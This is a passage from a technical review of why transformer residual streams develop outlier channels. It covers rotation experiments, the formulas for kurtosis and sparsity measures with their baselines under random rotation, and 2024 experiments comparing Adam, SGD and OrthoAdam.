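Deleting the outlier channels of larger models had severely damaged them, so a model can depend heavily on the information in its outlier channels without needing that information to be aligned with individual channels. The result also confirms, for this model, the rotation symmetry that Elhage and colleagues described in 2021. They were wrong, however, to expect that training would leave the axes without any special significance.

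### Building rotations into training

Rotating a finished model tests only the forward pass. Rounding might still matter during training, because the coordinates of the gradient can differ by many orders of magnitude. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained new models with rotations built in.

They generated random rotation matrices at the start, kept them fixed, and applied one every time a layer read from or wrote to the stream. Leaving normalization aside, an MLP layer in such a model computes

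$$x \mapsto x + R_2^\top W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}R_1 x),$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the fixed rotations and training adjusts only $W_{in}$ and $W_{out}$. The model can still represent exactly the same functions as before, since $W_{in}$ can absorb $R_1$ and $W_{out}$ can absorb $R_2^\top$. In the "shared rotation" model, every read and write used the same matrix, so that $R_1 = R_2 = R$ throughout. In the "independent rotations" model, each read and each write had its own.

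In these models, one can measure kurtosis on either the stream as stored, $x$, or the vector just after the rotation, $R_1x$, which an MLP layer multiplies by its weights. Elhage and colleagues called the axes of this second vector the computation basis. In an ordinary transformer, the two vectors are the same.

| Model | Kurtosis of the stored stream | Kurtosis in the computation basis |
|---|---|---|
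| Ordinary transformer | Far above 3 | The same axes |
| Shared rotation | Almost exactly 3 | Far above 3, much like the ordinary model |
| Independent rotations | Almost exactly 3 | Slightly above 3, mostly in early layers |

With a shared rotation, the outliers appeared on the axes in which the layers store their weights, not on those in which the software stores the stream and adds up the layers' contributions. If the outliers had served to keep large numbers from degrading the precision of small ones in those sums, they should have been on the axes in which the stream is stored, because the sums are computed there. Elhage and colleagues regarded this as strong evidence against the floating-point hypothesis.

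A little algebra shows why the evidence is strong, and also how narrow it is. Multiply the layer's formula by $R$ and write $y$ for $Rx$. It becomes

$$y \mapsto y + W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}y),$$

which is the formula for an ordinary transformer. Provided the initial token vectors and the final predictions go through the same rotation, the shared-rotation model is an ordinary transformer in the variable $y$, and Adam updates its weights in the ordinary way. The only thing that has changed is how the stream's numbers are rounded. Heavy tails in $y$ are therefore what one should expect unless that rounding is responsible for them. By the same reasoning, this run can't distinguish Adam from any other cause that acts on the weights. Nor does it exclude every form of the floating-point hypothesis, because rounding inside the layers still happens in the computation basis. Elhage and colleagues called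 their case strong but "not completely airtight".

The independent-rotations model is a more substantial change because no single change of variables can undo all its rotations. In this model, the heavy tails nearly vanished even in the layers' own axes. Elhage and colleagues inferred that a single layer can produce only a small effect, and that the large outliers emerge when all the layers share a basis and establish them together.

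A possible explanation is that training biases every layer slightly towards its own axes. In an ordinary transformer, all the layers have the same axes, so a channel that one layer makes slightly larger is also an axis for the next layer, and the biases can add up. With independent rotations, an axis of one layer is a random-looking mixture of channels in every other layer, so the biases shouldn't add up. This interpretation fits the agreement between layers that Dettmers described, but the experiment doesn't show the process happening step by step.

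The near-normal kurtosis of this model (close to 3) also leaves the size of the large components uncertain. They might have shrunk, or they might be as large as ever but point in directions that are not axes for any layer. Each layer could still learn to read such a direction through its own rotation.

### A side effect of training?

Both rotated models learned as well as the ordinary one. Their losses differed slightly at first but converged to within noise after about a billion tokens of training. Elhage and colleagues took this in itself as moderate evidence against the floating-point hypothesis, because a network that needed particular axes for precision should have learned less well when its layers worked in many unrelated ones. They also concluded that transformers don't need a privileged basis to train or function properly, and that the one that appears is mostly a side effect.

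That is right for the rotations they tried, but it doesn't extend to every rotation of the weights. Maes and colleagues trained networks with Adam in randomly rotated coordinates, and found that rotating the whole parameter space slowed training by 16% for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and by 96% for a small image transformer. Rotations with a narrower scope slowed training less, and one kind didn't slow it. The rotations of Elhage and colleagues are also narrow, since they mix the stream's channels but don't rotate the neurons or mix weights from different layers. Adam evidently benefits from some of the structure in a transformer's native coordinates, but not noticeably from the stream's axes.

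Singh found something similar on a much smaller scale, in a matrix-fitting problem. Rotating the axes changed the matrix Adam arrived at by about a third of its size, but made no systematic difference to the quality of the result over twelve instances.

### Why suspicion fell on Adam

Elhage and colleagues had excluded LayerNorm, and floating-point arithmetic looked like an unlikely cause. The strongest remaining operation they knew of that depends on the axes was the optimizer, Adam.

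Adam can affect the axes of the stream even though it acts on weights and not on activations, because each weight in $W_{in}$ links one channel to one neuron, and each weight in $W_{out}$ links one neuron to one channel. When Adam rescales each weight's update separately, it also treats the channels separately, and so privileges the basis in which the software stores the weights. In the shared-rotation model, that is the computation basis, where the heavy tails appeared.

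This is still an argument by elimination, so it depends on the list of candidate causes being complete. Elhage and colleagues called their conclusion about Adam provisional and allowed that some unidentified mechanism might also be involved. They were much more confident about the causes they had ruled out. They did not change the optimizer in any of their experiments. They listed several follow-up experiments that could strengthen the case but chose not to pursue them.

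They also did not explain how Adam would produce outliers. An optimizer that depends on the axes can treat channels differently, but this doesn't explain why a few channels should become enormous while the rest stay small. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, tested Adam's suspected role directly by replacing it with SGD, but still listed the exact mechanism as an open question. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) describes a different test, which keeps Adam but computes its updates in rotated axes.

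## The formulas, their values under random rotation, and how they mislead

Researchers who later tested Adam directly judged their results mostly by kurtosis, but they did not all use the same formula. Depending on the formula, a value of 100 may come from one large channel, from a thousand sparse features or from a single unusual token. Telling these cases apart takes some arithmetic with Gaussian numbers. The examples use 1,280 channels, the width of the model that Elhage and colleagues studied.

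### The formulas

Let $x_{tj}$ be the activation of channel $j$ at token $t$, with $n$ tokens and $d$ channels. Kurtosis across channels takes one token at a time:

$$\kappa_t=\frac{\frac1d\sum_j (x_{tj}-\mu_t)^4}{\Bigl(\frac1d\sum_j (x_{tj}-\mu_t)^2\Bigr)^2},\qquad \mu_t=\frac1d\sum_j x_{tj}.$$

This is the kurtosis that Elhage and colleagues used, and *From Attention to Activation* computes it at every layer and token position. Other researchers leave out the mean $\mu_t$, which gives an uncentred kurtosis. Hernández-Cano, Garbaya and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale*, do so because the 8-bit arithmetic they study does not shift its inputs either. (Their printed formula divides by the variance of the squared entries, which must be a misprint. Taken literally, it would give 1.5 for a Gaussian and fall towards 1 as outliers grew.)

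Kurtosis of channel sizes averages over tokens before it compares channels. Each channel's size is its root-mean-square activation $s_j$, and the statistic is

$$K_s=\frac{\frac1d\sum_j s_j^4}{\Bigl(\frac1d\sum_j s_j^2\Bigr)^2},\qquad s_j=\sqrt{\tfrac1n\sum_t x_{tj}^2}.$$

*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci et al., 2024) uses $K_s$ to track outlier channels. The order of the two steps matters. Suppose each token has one nonzero channel, and every channel is nonzero equally often and with the same magnitude. Each token's kurtosis is then at its maximum, but all channels have the same size over the whole text, so $K_s$ is at its minimum of 1. A high $K_s$ is a sign that some channels stay large across tokens, and features that are active only occasionally need not raise it.

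The table lists these statistics and related ones. The last column gives the value expected at a width of 1,280 if the native axes are no different from random ones.

| Statistic | Formula | Range | After a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis across channels | $\kappa_t$, averaged over tokens | 1 to $d-2+\frac{1}{d-1}$ | 3.0 |
| Pooled kurtosis | The same ratio over all $nd$ entries at once | 1 to about $nd$ | 3 or more |
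| Kurtosis of channel sizes | $K_s$ | 1 to $d$ | Between 1 and 3 |
| Max-to-median ratio | $\max_j \lvert x_{tj}\rvert \,/\, \mathrm{median}_j \lvert x_{tj}\rvert$ | 1 upwards | 5.2 |
| Max-to-mean ratio | $\max_j \lvert x_{tj}\rvert \,/\, \mathrm{mean}_j \lvert x_{tj}\rvert$ | 1 to $d$ | 4.4 |
| Largest entry over norm | $\max_j \lvert x_{tj}\rvert \,/\, \sqrt{\sum_j x_{tj}^2}$ | $1/\sqrt d$ to 1 | 0.10 |
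| Fixed-dimension ratio | $\max_j a_j \,/\, \mathrm{median}_j\, a_j$, with $a_j=\mathrm{mean}_t \lvert x_{tj}\rvert$ | 1 upwards | Between 1 and about 5 |
| Kurtosis across inputs | The kurtosis of one channel's $n$ values | 1 to $n-2+\frac{1}{n-1}$ | About 3 or more |
| Treves–Rolls measure | $A=(\mathrm{mean}_t \lvert x_{tj}\rvert)^2 \,/\, \mathrm{mean}_t\, x_{tj}^2$ | $1/n$ to 1 | About 0.64 |
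| Hoyer's measure | $\bigl(\sqrt n-\sum_t \lvert x_{tj}\rvert / \sqrt{\sum_t x_{tj}^2}\bigr) \,/\, (\sqrt n-1)$ | 0 to 1 | About 0.20 |

Some of these names are ambiguous. He et al. abbreviate the max-to-median ratio as MMR. *Beyond Outliers* (Vlassis, Ashkboos et al., 2025) expands MMR as "max-to-mean" in its abstract and "max-to-median" in its body. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) reports an average kurtosis of "activation tensors" over all layers, which could mean either pooled kurtosis or kurtosis across channels. The fixed-dimension ratio comes from Vemula's *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), which pairs it with excess kurtosis. Like $K_s$, this ratio averages each channel over tokens before comparing channels.

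The last three rows measure sparsity per axis, meaning how rarely a single channel is strongly active. The Treves–Rolls measure $A$, which comes from neuroscience, is lower for sparser channels and equals 1 when a channel's magnitude is constant. Hoyer's measure equals $(1-\sqrt A)/(1-1/\sqrt n)$, so the two always rank channels by sparsity in the same order. Either can also describe a token's vector, with $d$ in place of $n$. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) uses Hoyer's measure alongside excess kurtosis, which is sensible because the two can disagree.

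### Where the value of 3 comes from

A random rotation keeps a vector's length and makes its direction random. To find the rotated vector's average kurtosis, we therefore need only the average fourth power of one coordinate of a random unit vector $u$.

Draw $d$ independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $g$ be the vector they form. It has a length $r$ and a direction $u$, which are independent of each other, so the average of $g_1^4$ is the average of $r^4$ times the average of $u_1^4$. The fourth power of a standard Gaussian averages 3. The squared length $r^2$ is a sum of $d$ squared Gaussians, with mean $d$ and variance $2d$, so $r^4$ averages $d^2+2d$. Hence

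$$\mathbb{E}[u_1^4]=\frac{3}{d(d+2)}.$$

The uncentred kurtosis of a unit vector $u$ with $d$ channels is $d\sum_j u_j^4$, which averages $3d/(d+2)$ under random rotation. For 1,280 channels the average is 2.995, and subtracting the mean leaves it unchanged to five decimal places. Because this average is so close to 3, Elhage and colleagues could find values of almost exactly 3. Across rotations, a single vector's kurtosis has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{24/d}$, or 0.14 for 1,280 channels.

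The ratios follow from the size of the largest coordinate. A Gaussian value exceeds 3.36 standard deviations in magnitude about once in 1,280 draws, and the largest of 1,280 draws averages about 3.5. The mean magnitude of a Gaussian is 0.80 standard deviations and the median is 0.67, which gives 4.4 for max-to-mean and 5.2 for max-to-median. A stream without any outliers therefore has a max-to-median ratio of about 5. This ratio rises with width, to about 6 at 16,384 channels.

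Kurtosis of channel sizes has no single baseline. Let $p_i$ be the share of the activations' total squared size that lies along their $i$-th principal direction. Averaging over random rotations gives

$$\mathbb{E}[K_s]=\frac{d}{d+2}\Bigl(1+2\sum_i p_i^2\Bigr).$$

If the activations spread evenly over all directions, a random rotation makes all the channels equally large and the value is 1. If every token lies along the same direction, the rotated value is close to 3. A value of 2 in the native basis might therefore indicate basis alignment in one model but not in another, and we can only tell by comparing it with the value for a rotated copy of the same activations. Outlier channels can produce values in the thousands, which are large enough to indicate alignment without that comparison.

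Kurtosis across inputs also lacks an exact baseline. Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, prove a general version of the mixing rule behind independent component analysis. Take independent quantities with equal variance and the same excess kurtosis $\gamma$, and mix them with weights $a_i$ whose squares sum to 1. The mixture has excess kurtosis

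$$\gamma\sum_i a_i^4,$$

which is of order $\gamma/d$ when no single weight dominates. For a random rotation the sum is about $3/(d+2)$. Suppose that each of 1,280 channels carries an independent feature that is +1 or −1 on 1% of tokens and 0 otherwise. Its kurtosis is 100, so $\gamma$ is 97, and after rotation about 0.23 of that excess is left. The rotated channels have a kurtosis of 3.2 rather than 3. The remainder reflects the tokens and has nothing to do with the axes: about 13 features are active on average, and tokens with more of them have longer vectors. Ji and colleagues treat independence as an approximation, and in a trained network it is a rough one.

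### One shared direction and one rotation

In a model with outlier channels, averaging over tokens removes little of the noise of 0.14, because the tokens mostly point the same way and a single rotation moves them all together. If 1,024 tokens pointed in unrelated directions, averaging would shrink the noise to 0.004.

Suppose that every token's vector is a fixed vector $s$ plus Gaussian noise of equal size in every channel, and that $s$ accounts for a fraction $f$ of the squared length. For a wide vector, the average uncentred kurtosis is approximately

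$$\kappa = 3+f^2(\kappa_s-3),$$

where $\kappa_s$ is the kurtosis of $s$ itself. Rotating the activations replaces $\kappa_s$ by a random value around 3 with a standard deviation of 0.14, and every token gets the same value. If $f$ is 0.9, the average over a million tokens still varies by about 0.11 between rotations. This noise is irrelevant when the native kurtosis is in the hundreds. It does matter for small departures, such as the slightly raised kurtosis that Elhage and colleagues found in their model with independent rotations. Each of its layers sees the stream through one fixed random rotation, so part of a small excess in any one layer could be chance.

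The formula also shows that not every rotation gives 3. Researchers who compress models often use randomized Hadamard matrices, whose entries all have the same magnitude. Such a matrix spreads a single large channel into entries of equal size, so $\kappa_s$ is 1, and with $f$ at 0.9 the kurtosis drops to 1.4. *KurTail* (2025) describes a method that searches for the rotation with the lowest kurtosis, which brings the activations closer to a uniform distribution, whose kurtosis is 1.8. The baseline of 3 applies to rotations drawn uniformly at random, so a study that uses another kind needs its own baseline.

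Centring can also change the kurtosis. *From Attention to Activation* describes a rotation that spreads the outlier evenly over all the channels with the same sign. Subtracting the mean then removes the outlier completely, and the centred kurtosis is 3. Without centring, a spike of 1,280 in unit noise would give a kurtosis just above 1 after the same rotation. He and colleagues found that centring made no qualitative difference to their measurements, so it matters mostly in constructed examples.

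### The ceiling, and one spike in Gaussian noise

The sum of fourth powers $\sum_j x_j^4$ can never exceed $(\sum_j x_j^2)^2$, and the two are equal when only one channel is nonzero. Uncentred kurtosis is therefore at most $d$. The same vector also gives the highest centred kurtosis. If one channel holds 1 and the rest hold 0, the mean is $1/d$ and the variance is $(d-1)/d^2$. The fourth central moment is $(d-1)(d^2-3d+3)/d^4$, and dividing it by the squared variance gives

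$$\frac{d^2-3d+3}{d-1}=d-2+\frac{1}{d-1}.$$

Kurtosis can be at most 766 in a stream with 768 channels, 1,278 with 1,280 and 4,094 with 4,096. A value of 1,000 is therefore impossible with 768 channels, close to the maximum with 1,280 and moderate with 4,096.

*From Attention to Activation* models a token with one outlier as Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every channel, plus an extra value $a$ in one channel. The table applies several statistics to that model. The Gini index, in the last column, measures inequality on a scale from 0, when all magnitudes are equal, to nearly 1, when only one channel is nonzero.

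| Extra value $a$ | Kurtosis | Max-to-median | Largest over norm | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 5.2 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 8.9 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 75 | 30 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 1,005 | 148 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 1,275 | 1,480 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.70 |

If the spiked channel has no noise of its own, a spike of 20 gives a kurtosis of 74 instead of 75. After a random rotation, every row has roughly the values in the top row.

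A spike of 6 standard deviations barely raises kurtosis. Larger spikes raise it steeply until it levels off near its maximum. Between spikes of 100 and 1,000 standard deviations, kurtosis rises by only about a quarter, while the max-to-median ratio rises tenfold. The max-to-median ratio is therefore better for comparing the sizes of very large outliers.

Width affects the result in both directions. For a single spike, $\kappa_s$ is $d$ and $f$ is $a^2/(a^2+d)$, so the excess kurtosis is roughly

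$$\frac{d\,a^4}{(a^2+d)^2}.$$

For a fixed $a$, the kurtosis peaks when $d$ equals $a^2$. A spike of 20 gives a kurtosis of 75 in 1,280 channels but 35 in 4,096, because the noise in the extra channels dilutes the spike. A spike of 100 gives about 1,000 in 1,280 channels and 2,100 in 4,096, where the maximum possible kurtosis is higher.

*From Attention to Activation* argues that kurtosis should grow in proportion to width, on the assumption that the largest activation is at least as big as the number of channels. Its measurements on four GPT-2-style models trained in the ordinary way do show growth. They look different as a share of the ceiling:

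| Width | Kurtosis, first token | Share of ceiling | Kurtosis, other tokens | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 314 | 62% | 78 | 15% |
| 768 | 515 | 67% | 142 | 18% |
| 1,024 | 820 | 80% | 162 | 16% |
| 2,048 | 1,657 | 81% | 352 | 17% |

For tokens after the first, kurtosis rises 4.5-fold but stays at nearly the same percentage of its ceiling. Almost all of that growth comes from the increase in width, and the outliers may well take up the same portion of the vector in the largest model as in the smallest. For the first token, the percentage rises. These percentages are only a rough guide, because they are averaged over layers and the models had different amounts of training, but they are still easier to compare than the raw kurtosis values.

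### Aligned features with a kurtosis of 3 or less

Elhage and colleagues noted that a kurtosis of 3 does not rule out a privileged basis, because the features' activations might be Gaussian. If the activations are also independent and have equal variance, with one feature per channel, rotating the axes does not change their distribution, so no statistic computed from the activations alone can reveal the alignment. Detecting it would require finding out what the channels represent, for example by comparing them with labelled properties of the input, as Bau and colleagues did for images.

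A kurtosis well below 3 is as much a sign of special axes as one well above it. For example, features that are always +1 or −1 give a kurtosis of 1, which *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes is the lowest value any distribution can have. A researcher looking only for heavy tails would miss these features, even though their kurtosis is more than 14 standard deviations below what a random rotation gives.

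The awkward cases lie between the two. Suppose each channel is either on, with value 1, or off, with value 0, and a fraction $p$ of the channels is on for any token. The kurtosis across channels is

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)}-3.$$

The kurtosis is 98 when 1% of the channels are on, 8.1 at 10% and 1 at 50%. It equals 3 when $p(1-p)$ is one sixth, at 21% and 79%. Even if each channel stood for exactly one property of the input, the kurtosis at 21% would match that of a random rotation. Uncentred kurtosis is $1/p$, which also equals 3 when a third of the channels are on, so it has the same problem there.

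The 21% code has the same kurtosis as a Gaussian but no tails, since all its entries are within two standard deviations of the mean. *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization* calls the usual reading of kurtosis as tail weight "somewhat misleading", and cites an older account in which kurtosis rises as probability moves from the shoulders of a distribution into both its centre and its tails. Westfall's view that only the tails matter is the better guide when kurtosis is very high. Many different shapes have a kurtosis near 3, so Ji and colleagues look at histograms and negentropy (another measure of distance from a Gaussian) alongside excess kurtosis.

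### Other measures of sparsity

Hoyer's measure and the Gini index both distinguish the 21% code from its random rotation. For wide vectors, an on-off code with a fraction $p$ of its channels on has a Hoyer measure of about $1-\sqrt p$ and a Gini index of about $1-p$. With 21% of the channels on, these are 0.54 and 0.79, against 0.21 and 0.41 after a random rotation. Hoyer's measure has a blind spot at about 64% on and the Gini index at about 59%. Kurtosis has different blind spots, so using two measures covers more cases than using either alone.

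Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, compared fifteen measures in a more systematic way. They set out six requirements, four of which economists had used for measures of inequality in wealth:

- **Robin Hood:** moving some of a large entry to a smaller one lowers sparsity.
- **Scaling:** multiplying every entry by the same number changes nothing.
- **Rising Tide:** adding the same amount to every entry lowers sparsity.
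- **Cloning:** joining the vector to an exact copy of itself changes nothing.
- **Bill Gates:** making one entry ever larger raises sparsity.
- **Babies:** adding zeros raises sparsity.

Only the Gini index meets all six. For magnitudes in increasing order, $c_{(1)}\le\dots\le c_{(N)}$, it is

$$1-2\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{c_{(k)}}{\sum_i c_i}\cdot\frac{N-k+\frac12}{N}.$$

Hoyer's measure fails only Cloning. Kurtosis, in the form that Hurley and Rickard tested, fails Robin Hood, Cloning and Babies. That is a little harsh, because their formula is $\sum_j c_j^4/(\sum_j c_j^2)^2$, without the factor $N$ that appears when the sums are averages. Copying a vector halves their version and leaves ordinary uncentred kurtosis alone. Adding a zero does not change their version and raises the ordinary one. With the factor restored, only the Robin Hood failure is left. (Centred kurtosis fails Rising Tide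 as well, since adding a constant to every entry does not affect it.)

Kurtosis fails the Robin Hood criterion, as Hurley and Rickard's counterexample, the vector (0.3, 1, 2), shows. Moving 0.01 from the middle entry to the smallest makes the vector more equal, but its uncentred kurtosis rises from 1.969 to 1.976. The entry of 2 supplies nearly all of the sum of fourth powers, so the change lowers that sum by a smaller proportion than it lowers the squared sum of squares. The effect is much stronger in a stream with outlier channels, where changes among the ordinary channels barely affect the kurtosis.

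Hurley and Rickard also measured on-off codes and found that kurtosis stays low over most of the range, then rises sharply as the code becomes very sparse. This follows from the formula $1/p$, since going from half the entries on to a quarter adds 2 to the kurtosis, while going from 2% to 1% adds 50. A small difference in kurtosis between two networks may thus reflect a large difference in how many features are active, or the reverse.

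The Gini index is a good candidate to replace kurtosis for testing whether many channels carry sparse features, because one spike of 20 raises it only from 0.41 to 0.42. The same stability makes it nearly useless for detecting a few outlier channels. Hurley and Rickard judged the measures as descriptions of sparsity, and a test for outliers has to meet different requirements.

### High values without aligned features

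A single large channel can push kurtosis close to its ceiling whatever the other channels contain. If one channel is fixed at 100 and the other 1,279 contain Gaussian noise of variance 1, as a mixture of features in random directions would produce, the kurtosis is about 1,000. Replacing the noise with 1,279 perfectly aligned features, each always +1 or −1, changes the kurtosis by less than 0.1, so we can't use it to tell whether those channels carry features or noise.

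Unequal channel scales raise kurtosis even without a conspicuous outlier. Suppose that channel $j$ holds Gaussian values with mean 0 and standard deviation $s_j$. Their fourth powers average $3s_j^4$ and their squares average $s_j^2$, so for a wide stream the uncentred kurtosis across channels is

$$\frac{3\cdot\frac1d\sum_j s_j^4}{\Bigl(\frac1d\sum_j s_j^2\Bigr)^2}=3K_s.$$

If every channel is Gaussian over tokens, but half have a standard deviation of 1 and half have 3, $K_s$ is 1.64 and the kurtosis is 4.9. The native axes are still special, since a random rotation would even out the scales and bring the kurtosis back to 3. But no channel is sparse, so it would be wrong to read 4.9 as a sign of sparse features. This mistake is easy to make when measuring the stream just after a normalization layer with a learned scale for each channel, because the layer can create unequal scales by itself.

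Pooling all the entries can produce an enormous kurtosis with no special axes at all. Take 1,024 tokens whose vectors point in random directions, and make the first one 100 times as long as the others. Each token on its own has a kurtosis of 3. The pooled value is 3 times the mean fourth power of the lengths, divided by the square of their mean second power:

$$3\times\frac{(100^4+1{,}023)/1{,}024}{\bigl((100^2+1{,}023)/1{,}024\bigr)^2}\approx 2{,}500.$$

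Rotating the activations preserves every vector's length, so it doesn't remove kurtosis caused by differences in length between tokens. If pooled kurtosis is 2,500 and stays near 2,500 after rotation, it reflects those differences. Kurtosis across inputs has the same weakness. In this example, the first token's long vector would give a typical channel a value of several hundred in both the native and rotated axes. In many language models, the first token has a far longer vector than the rest.

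### Checks

The easiest safeguard is to describe the statistic fully. For kurtosis, that means giving the width of the stream, the slice (one token, one channel or everything pooled), the number of tokens, and whether the formula subtracts the mean. The number of tokens matters most for kurtosis across inputs. With 1,000 tokens, this kurtosis cannot exceed about 998, and a feature that is active once in 100,000 tokens will probably not be active in the sample.

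The first token's kurtosis is worth reporting separately, because averaging token by token does not fully protect against its effect. If the first of 1,024 tokens has a kurtosis of 1,278 and the rest have 3, the average is 4.2, which looks like a mild tendency shared by all tokens. *From Attention to Activation* reports the first token separately. Vemula also divides the magnitude of the most prominent channel at the first token by its magnitude over all tokens. A ratio above 1 shows that the outlier is stronger at the start of the text.

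Standardizing each channel, by subtracting its mean over tokens and dividing by its standard deviation, removes differences in scale and outliers that are nearly constant. The kurtosis of the stream with standard deviations of 1 and 3 falls from 4.9 to 3. Features that are on for 1% of tokens keep a kurtosis of about 98, so this check separates unequal scales from sparse features quite well. However, a channel that is almost constant has a tiny standard deviation, so dividing by it magnifies any noise in the channel.

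Recomputing a statistic without the few largest channels shows how much of its value comes from them. In the example with a spike of 20, removing one channel lowers the kurtosis from 75 to 3. The channels should be chosen by their average size over many tokens, and the same ones removed from every token. Removing each token's largest entries instead would trim the tails of any distribution. For a Gaussian, trimming 1% of the entries lowers the kurtosis from 3 to about 2.7.

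Quantile-based versions of kurtosis don't require choosing how many channels to drop. Moors's 1988 version splits the sorted values into eight equal groups. It adds the distance between the first and third cut points to the distance between the fifth and seventh, then divides the sum by the distance between the second and sixth. A Gaussian gives 1.23, and one spike of any size among 1,280 channels barely changes that. Features active in only a few percent of channels barely change it either, so the statistic is useful alongside ordinary kurtosis but is a poor replacement for it.

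One rotation is enough to show that a kurtosis of 300 depends on the axes, but small differences require several. For example, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, matched units across pairs of language models and found an average correlation of 0.27 in the native axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. For kurtosis, averaging over ten rotations would reduce the noise due to a shared direction from 0.14 to about 0.04. Ten rotations also allow a test that needs no Gaussian theory. If the native axes were another random choice, they would have a higher kurtosis than all ten rotated copies only one time in eleven. With 99 rotations, that chance would fall to one in a hundred.

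## Adam against SGD: the optimizer experiments of 2024

In 2023, Elhage and colleagues named Adam as the most likely cause of basis alignment, but none of their experiments changed the optimizer. Two groups changed it the following year, and both tested the same prediction. If only Adam singles out the channels of a transformer, then training the same transformer with SGD should give a kurtosis of about 3. The prediction follows from a symmetry of SGD, which takes the same training path however the axes are rotated. SGD with momentum, which steps along a running average of recent gradients, has the same symmetry because rotating an average gives the same result as averaging rotated gradients. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Struggle with Large Convolution Kernels* (2026) proves, for image networks, that the symmetry also survives two common additions to SGD, weight decay, which shrinks every weight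 slightly at each step, and a cap on the gradient's length.

### A small model of children's stories

SGD is slow on transformers, so Caples and Neuhaus looked for the smallest model that would still develop outlier channels. A model with 12 million parameters was enough. They trained it with Adam on TinyStories, a synthetic collection of simple children's stories, in less than 15 minutes on an H100 GPU. During training, the excess kurtosis of the residual stream climbed above 100. When they trained an identical model using SGD with momentum, its excess kurtosis stayed at about 0. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

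Comparing the two models at equal loss answers the objection that the SGD model might lack outliers only because it had learned less. The SGD model's extra steps also gave outliers more time to appear. Caples and Neuhaus called their result conclusive, and for this model it is strong evidence that the choice of optimizer matters. But replacing Adam with SGD changes more than the dependence on axes. Adam also takes much larger steps than SGD on weights with small gradients, which could affect the stream in other ways. The comparison doesn't show which property of Adam is responsible for the outliers.

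### Four optimizers on GPT-2

In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues made a broader comparison using GPT-2-style models with about 130 million parameters and 768 channels. They left out the biases and, like Elhage and colleagues, used an RMSNorm with a single learned scale. They also replaced the attention softmax with a variant called softmax-1. The table gives the kurtosis across channels, averaged over layers.

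| Optimizer | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432 |
| RMSProp | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302 |
| SGD with momentum | 25.3 | 5.0 | 18 |
| SGD without momentum | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13 |

Like Adam, RMSProp rescales each weight's update, but it has no momentum. Kurtosis is high with these two optimizers and low with the two that don't rescale. Momentum alone therefore does not produce the outliers, although it may strengthen them when combined with rescaling.

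The SGD models trained for eight times as many steps as the others, but the one without momentum still predicted text much less well than the Adam model, so its kurtosis of 3.2 might partly reflect poor training. Poor training doesn't explain the result for SGD with momentum, which reached a better perplexity than Adam. Kaul and colleagues also trained an Adam model with the same design for 320,000 steps, as many as the SGD models. Its kurtosis was 175 at the first token and 144 at later ones. Adam therefore gives a far higher kurtosis than SGD with momentum, both at equal steps and at similar perplexity.

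The value of 5.0 is still higher than the theory predicts. With 768 channels, a randomly oriented vector has a kurtosis of 3 with a standard deviation of about 0.18, so 5.0 is more than ten standard deviations away. Neither SGD with momentum nor this normalization has preferred axes, so something else must have slightly favoured the native axes. Rounding errors could have done this, as could dropout, which switches off random channels during training, in any model that uses it.

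### OrthoAdam: Adam in random axes

Kaul and colleagues wanted an optimizer that would train as fast as Adam without producing outliers. Their answer, OrthoAdam, is Adam with a rotation before it and the reverse rotation after it. Before training, OrthoAdam draws a random orthogonal matrix $Q$ for each of the model's parameter arrays and keeps it fixed. Each training step then runs as follows:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ in the native axes, as usual.
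2. Rotate it: $\bar g = Qg$.
3. Update Adam's two running averages, one of $\bar g$ and one of its squared entries, in the rotated axes.
4. Divide the first average by the square root of the second, entry by entry, to get the step $\bar s$.
5. Rotate the step back, $s = Q^\top \bar s$, and subtract a small multiple of $s$ from the weights.

If $Q$ turns the earlier gradient of (5, 0) into (3, 4), Adam's step in the rotated axes is (1, 1), which becomes (1.4, −0.2) in the native axes. Ordinary Adam would have stepped along (1, 0). OrthoAdam therefore still depends on a choice of axes, but the axes are random and differ from one parameter array to the next.

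OrthoAdam, in which Kaul and colleagues put a rotation into the optimizer, is close to something Elhage and colleagues had already tried by putting rotations into the model. In their independent-rotations model, an MLP writes to the stream through the matrix $M = R_2^\top W_{out}$, while Adam adjusts $W_{out}$. The gradient for $W_{out}$ is $R_2$ times the gradient for $M$, and a change in $W_{out}$ is multiplied by $R_2^\top$ when it reaches $M$. A matrix like $M$ therefore changes exactly as it would under OrthoAdam with $Q = R_2$.

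With softmax-1 and the single-scale RMSNorm, replacing Adam with OrthoAdam reduced kurtosis from 140 to 3.0 in the same number of steps and raised perplexity only from 26.6 to 26.8. This comparison is more informative than the one with SGD because it changes only the axes in which Adam computes its updates, and keeps its momentum, its separate rescaling of each entry and its training length. In this architecture, therefore, Adam's use of the native axes produces the outliers.

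After 320,000 training steps instead of 40,000, a model of the same size and design had a kurtosis of 10 at the first token and 7 at later ones, rather than 3.0. Kaul and colleagues did not explain the small rises in its last layers. Their larger models stayed near 3. At 1.4 billion parameters, training with OrthoAdam and softmax-1 gave a kurtosis of 3.1 at the first token and 3.0 at later ones, compared with 1,657 and 352 for ordinary training. Perplexity was 13.3, compared with 13.4, so the large model evidently did not need outlier channels. Rounding its weights to 4 bits raised its perplexity only to 13.6, while the ordinary model's rose to more than 3,500.

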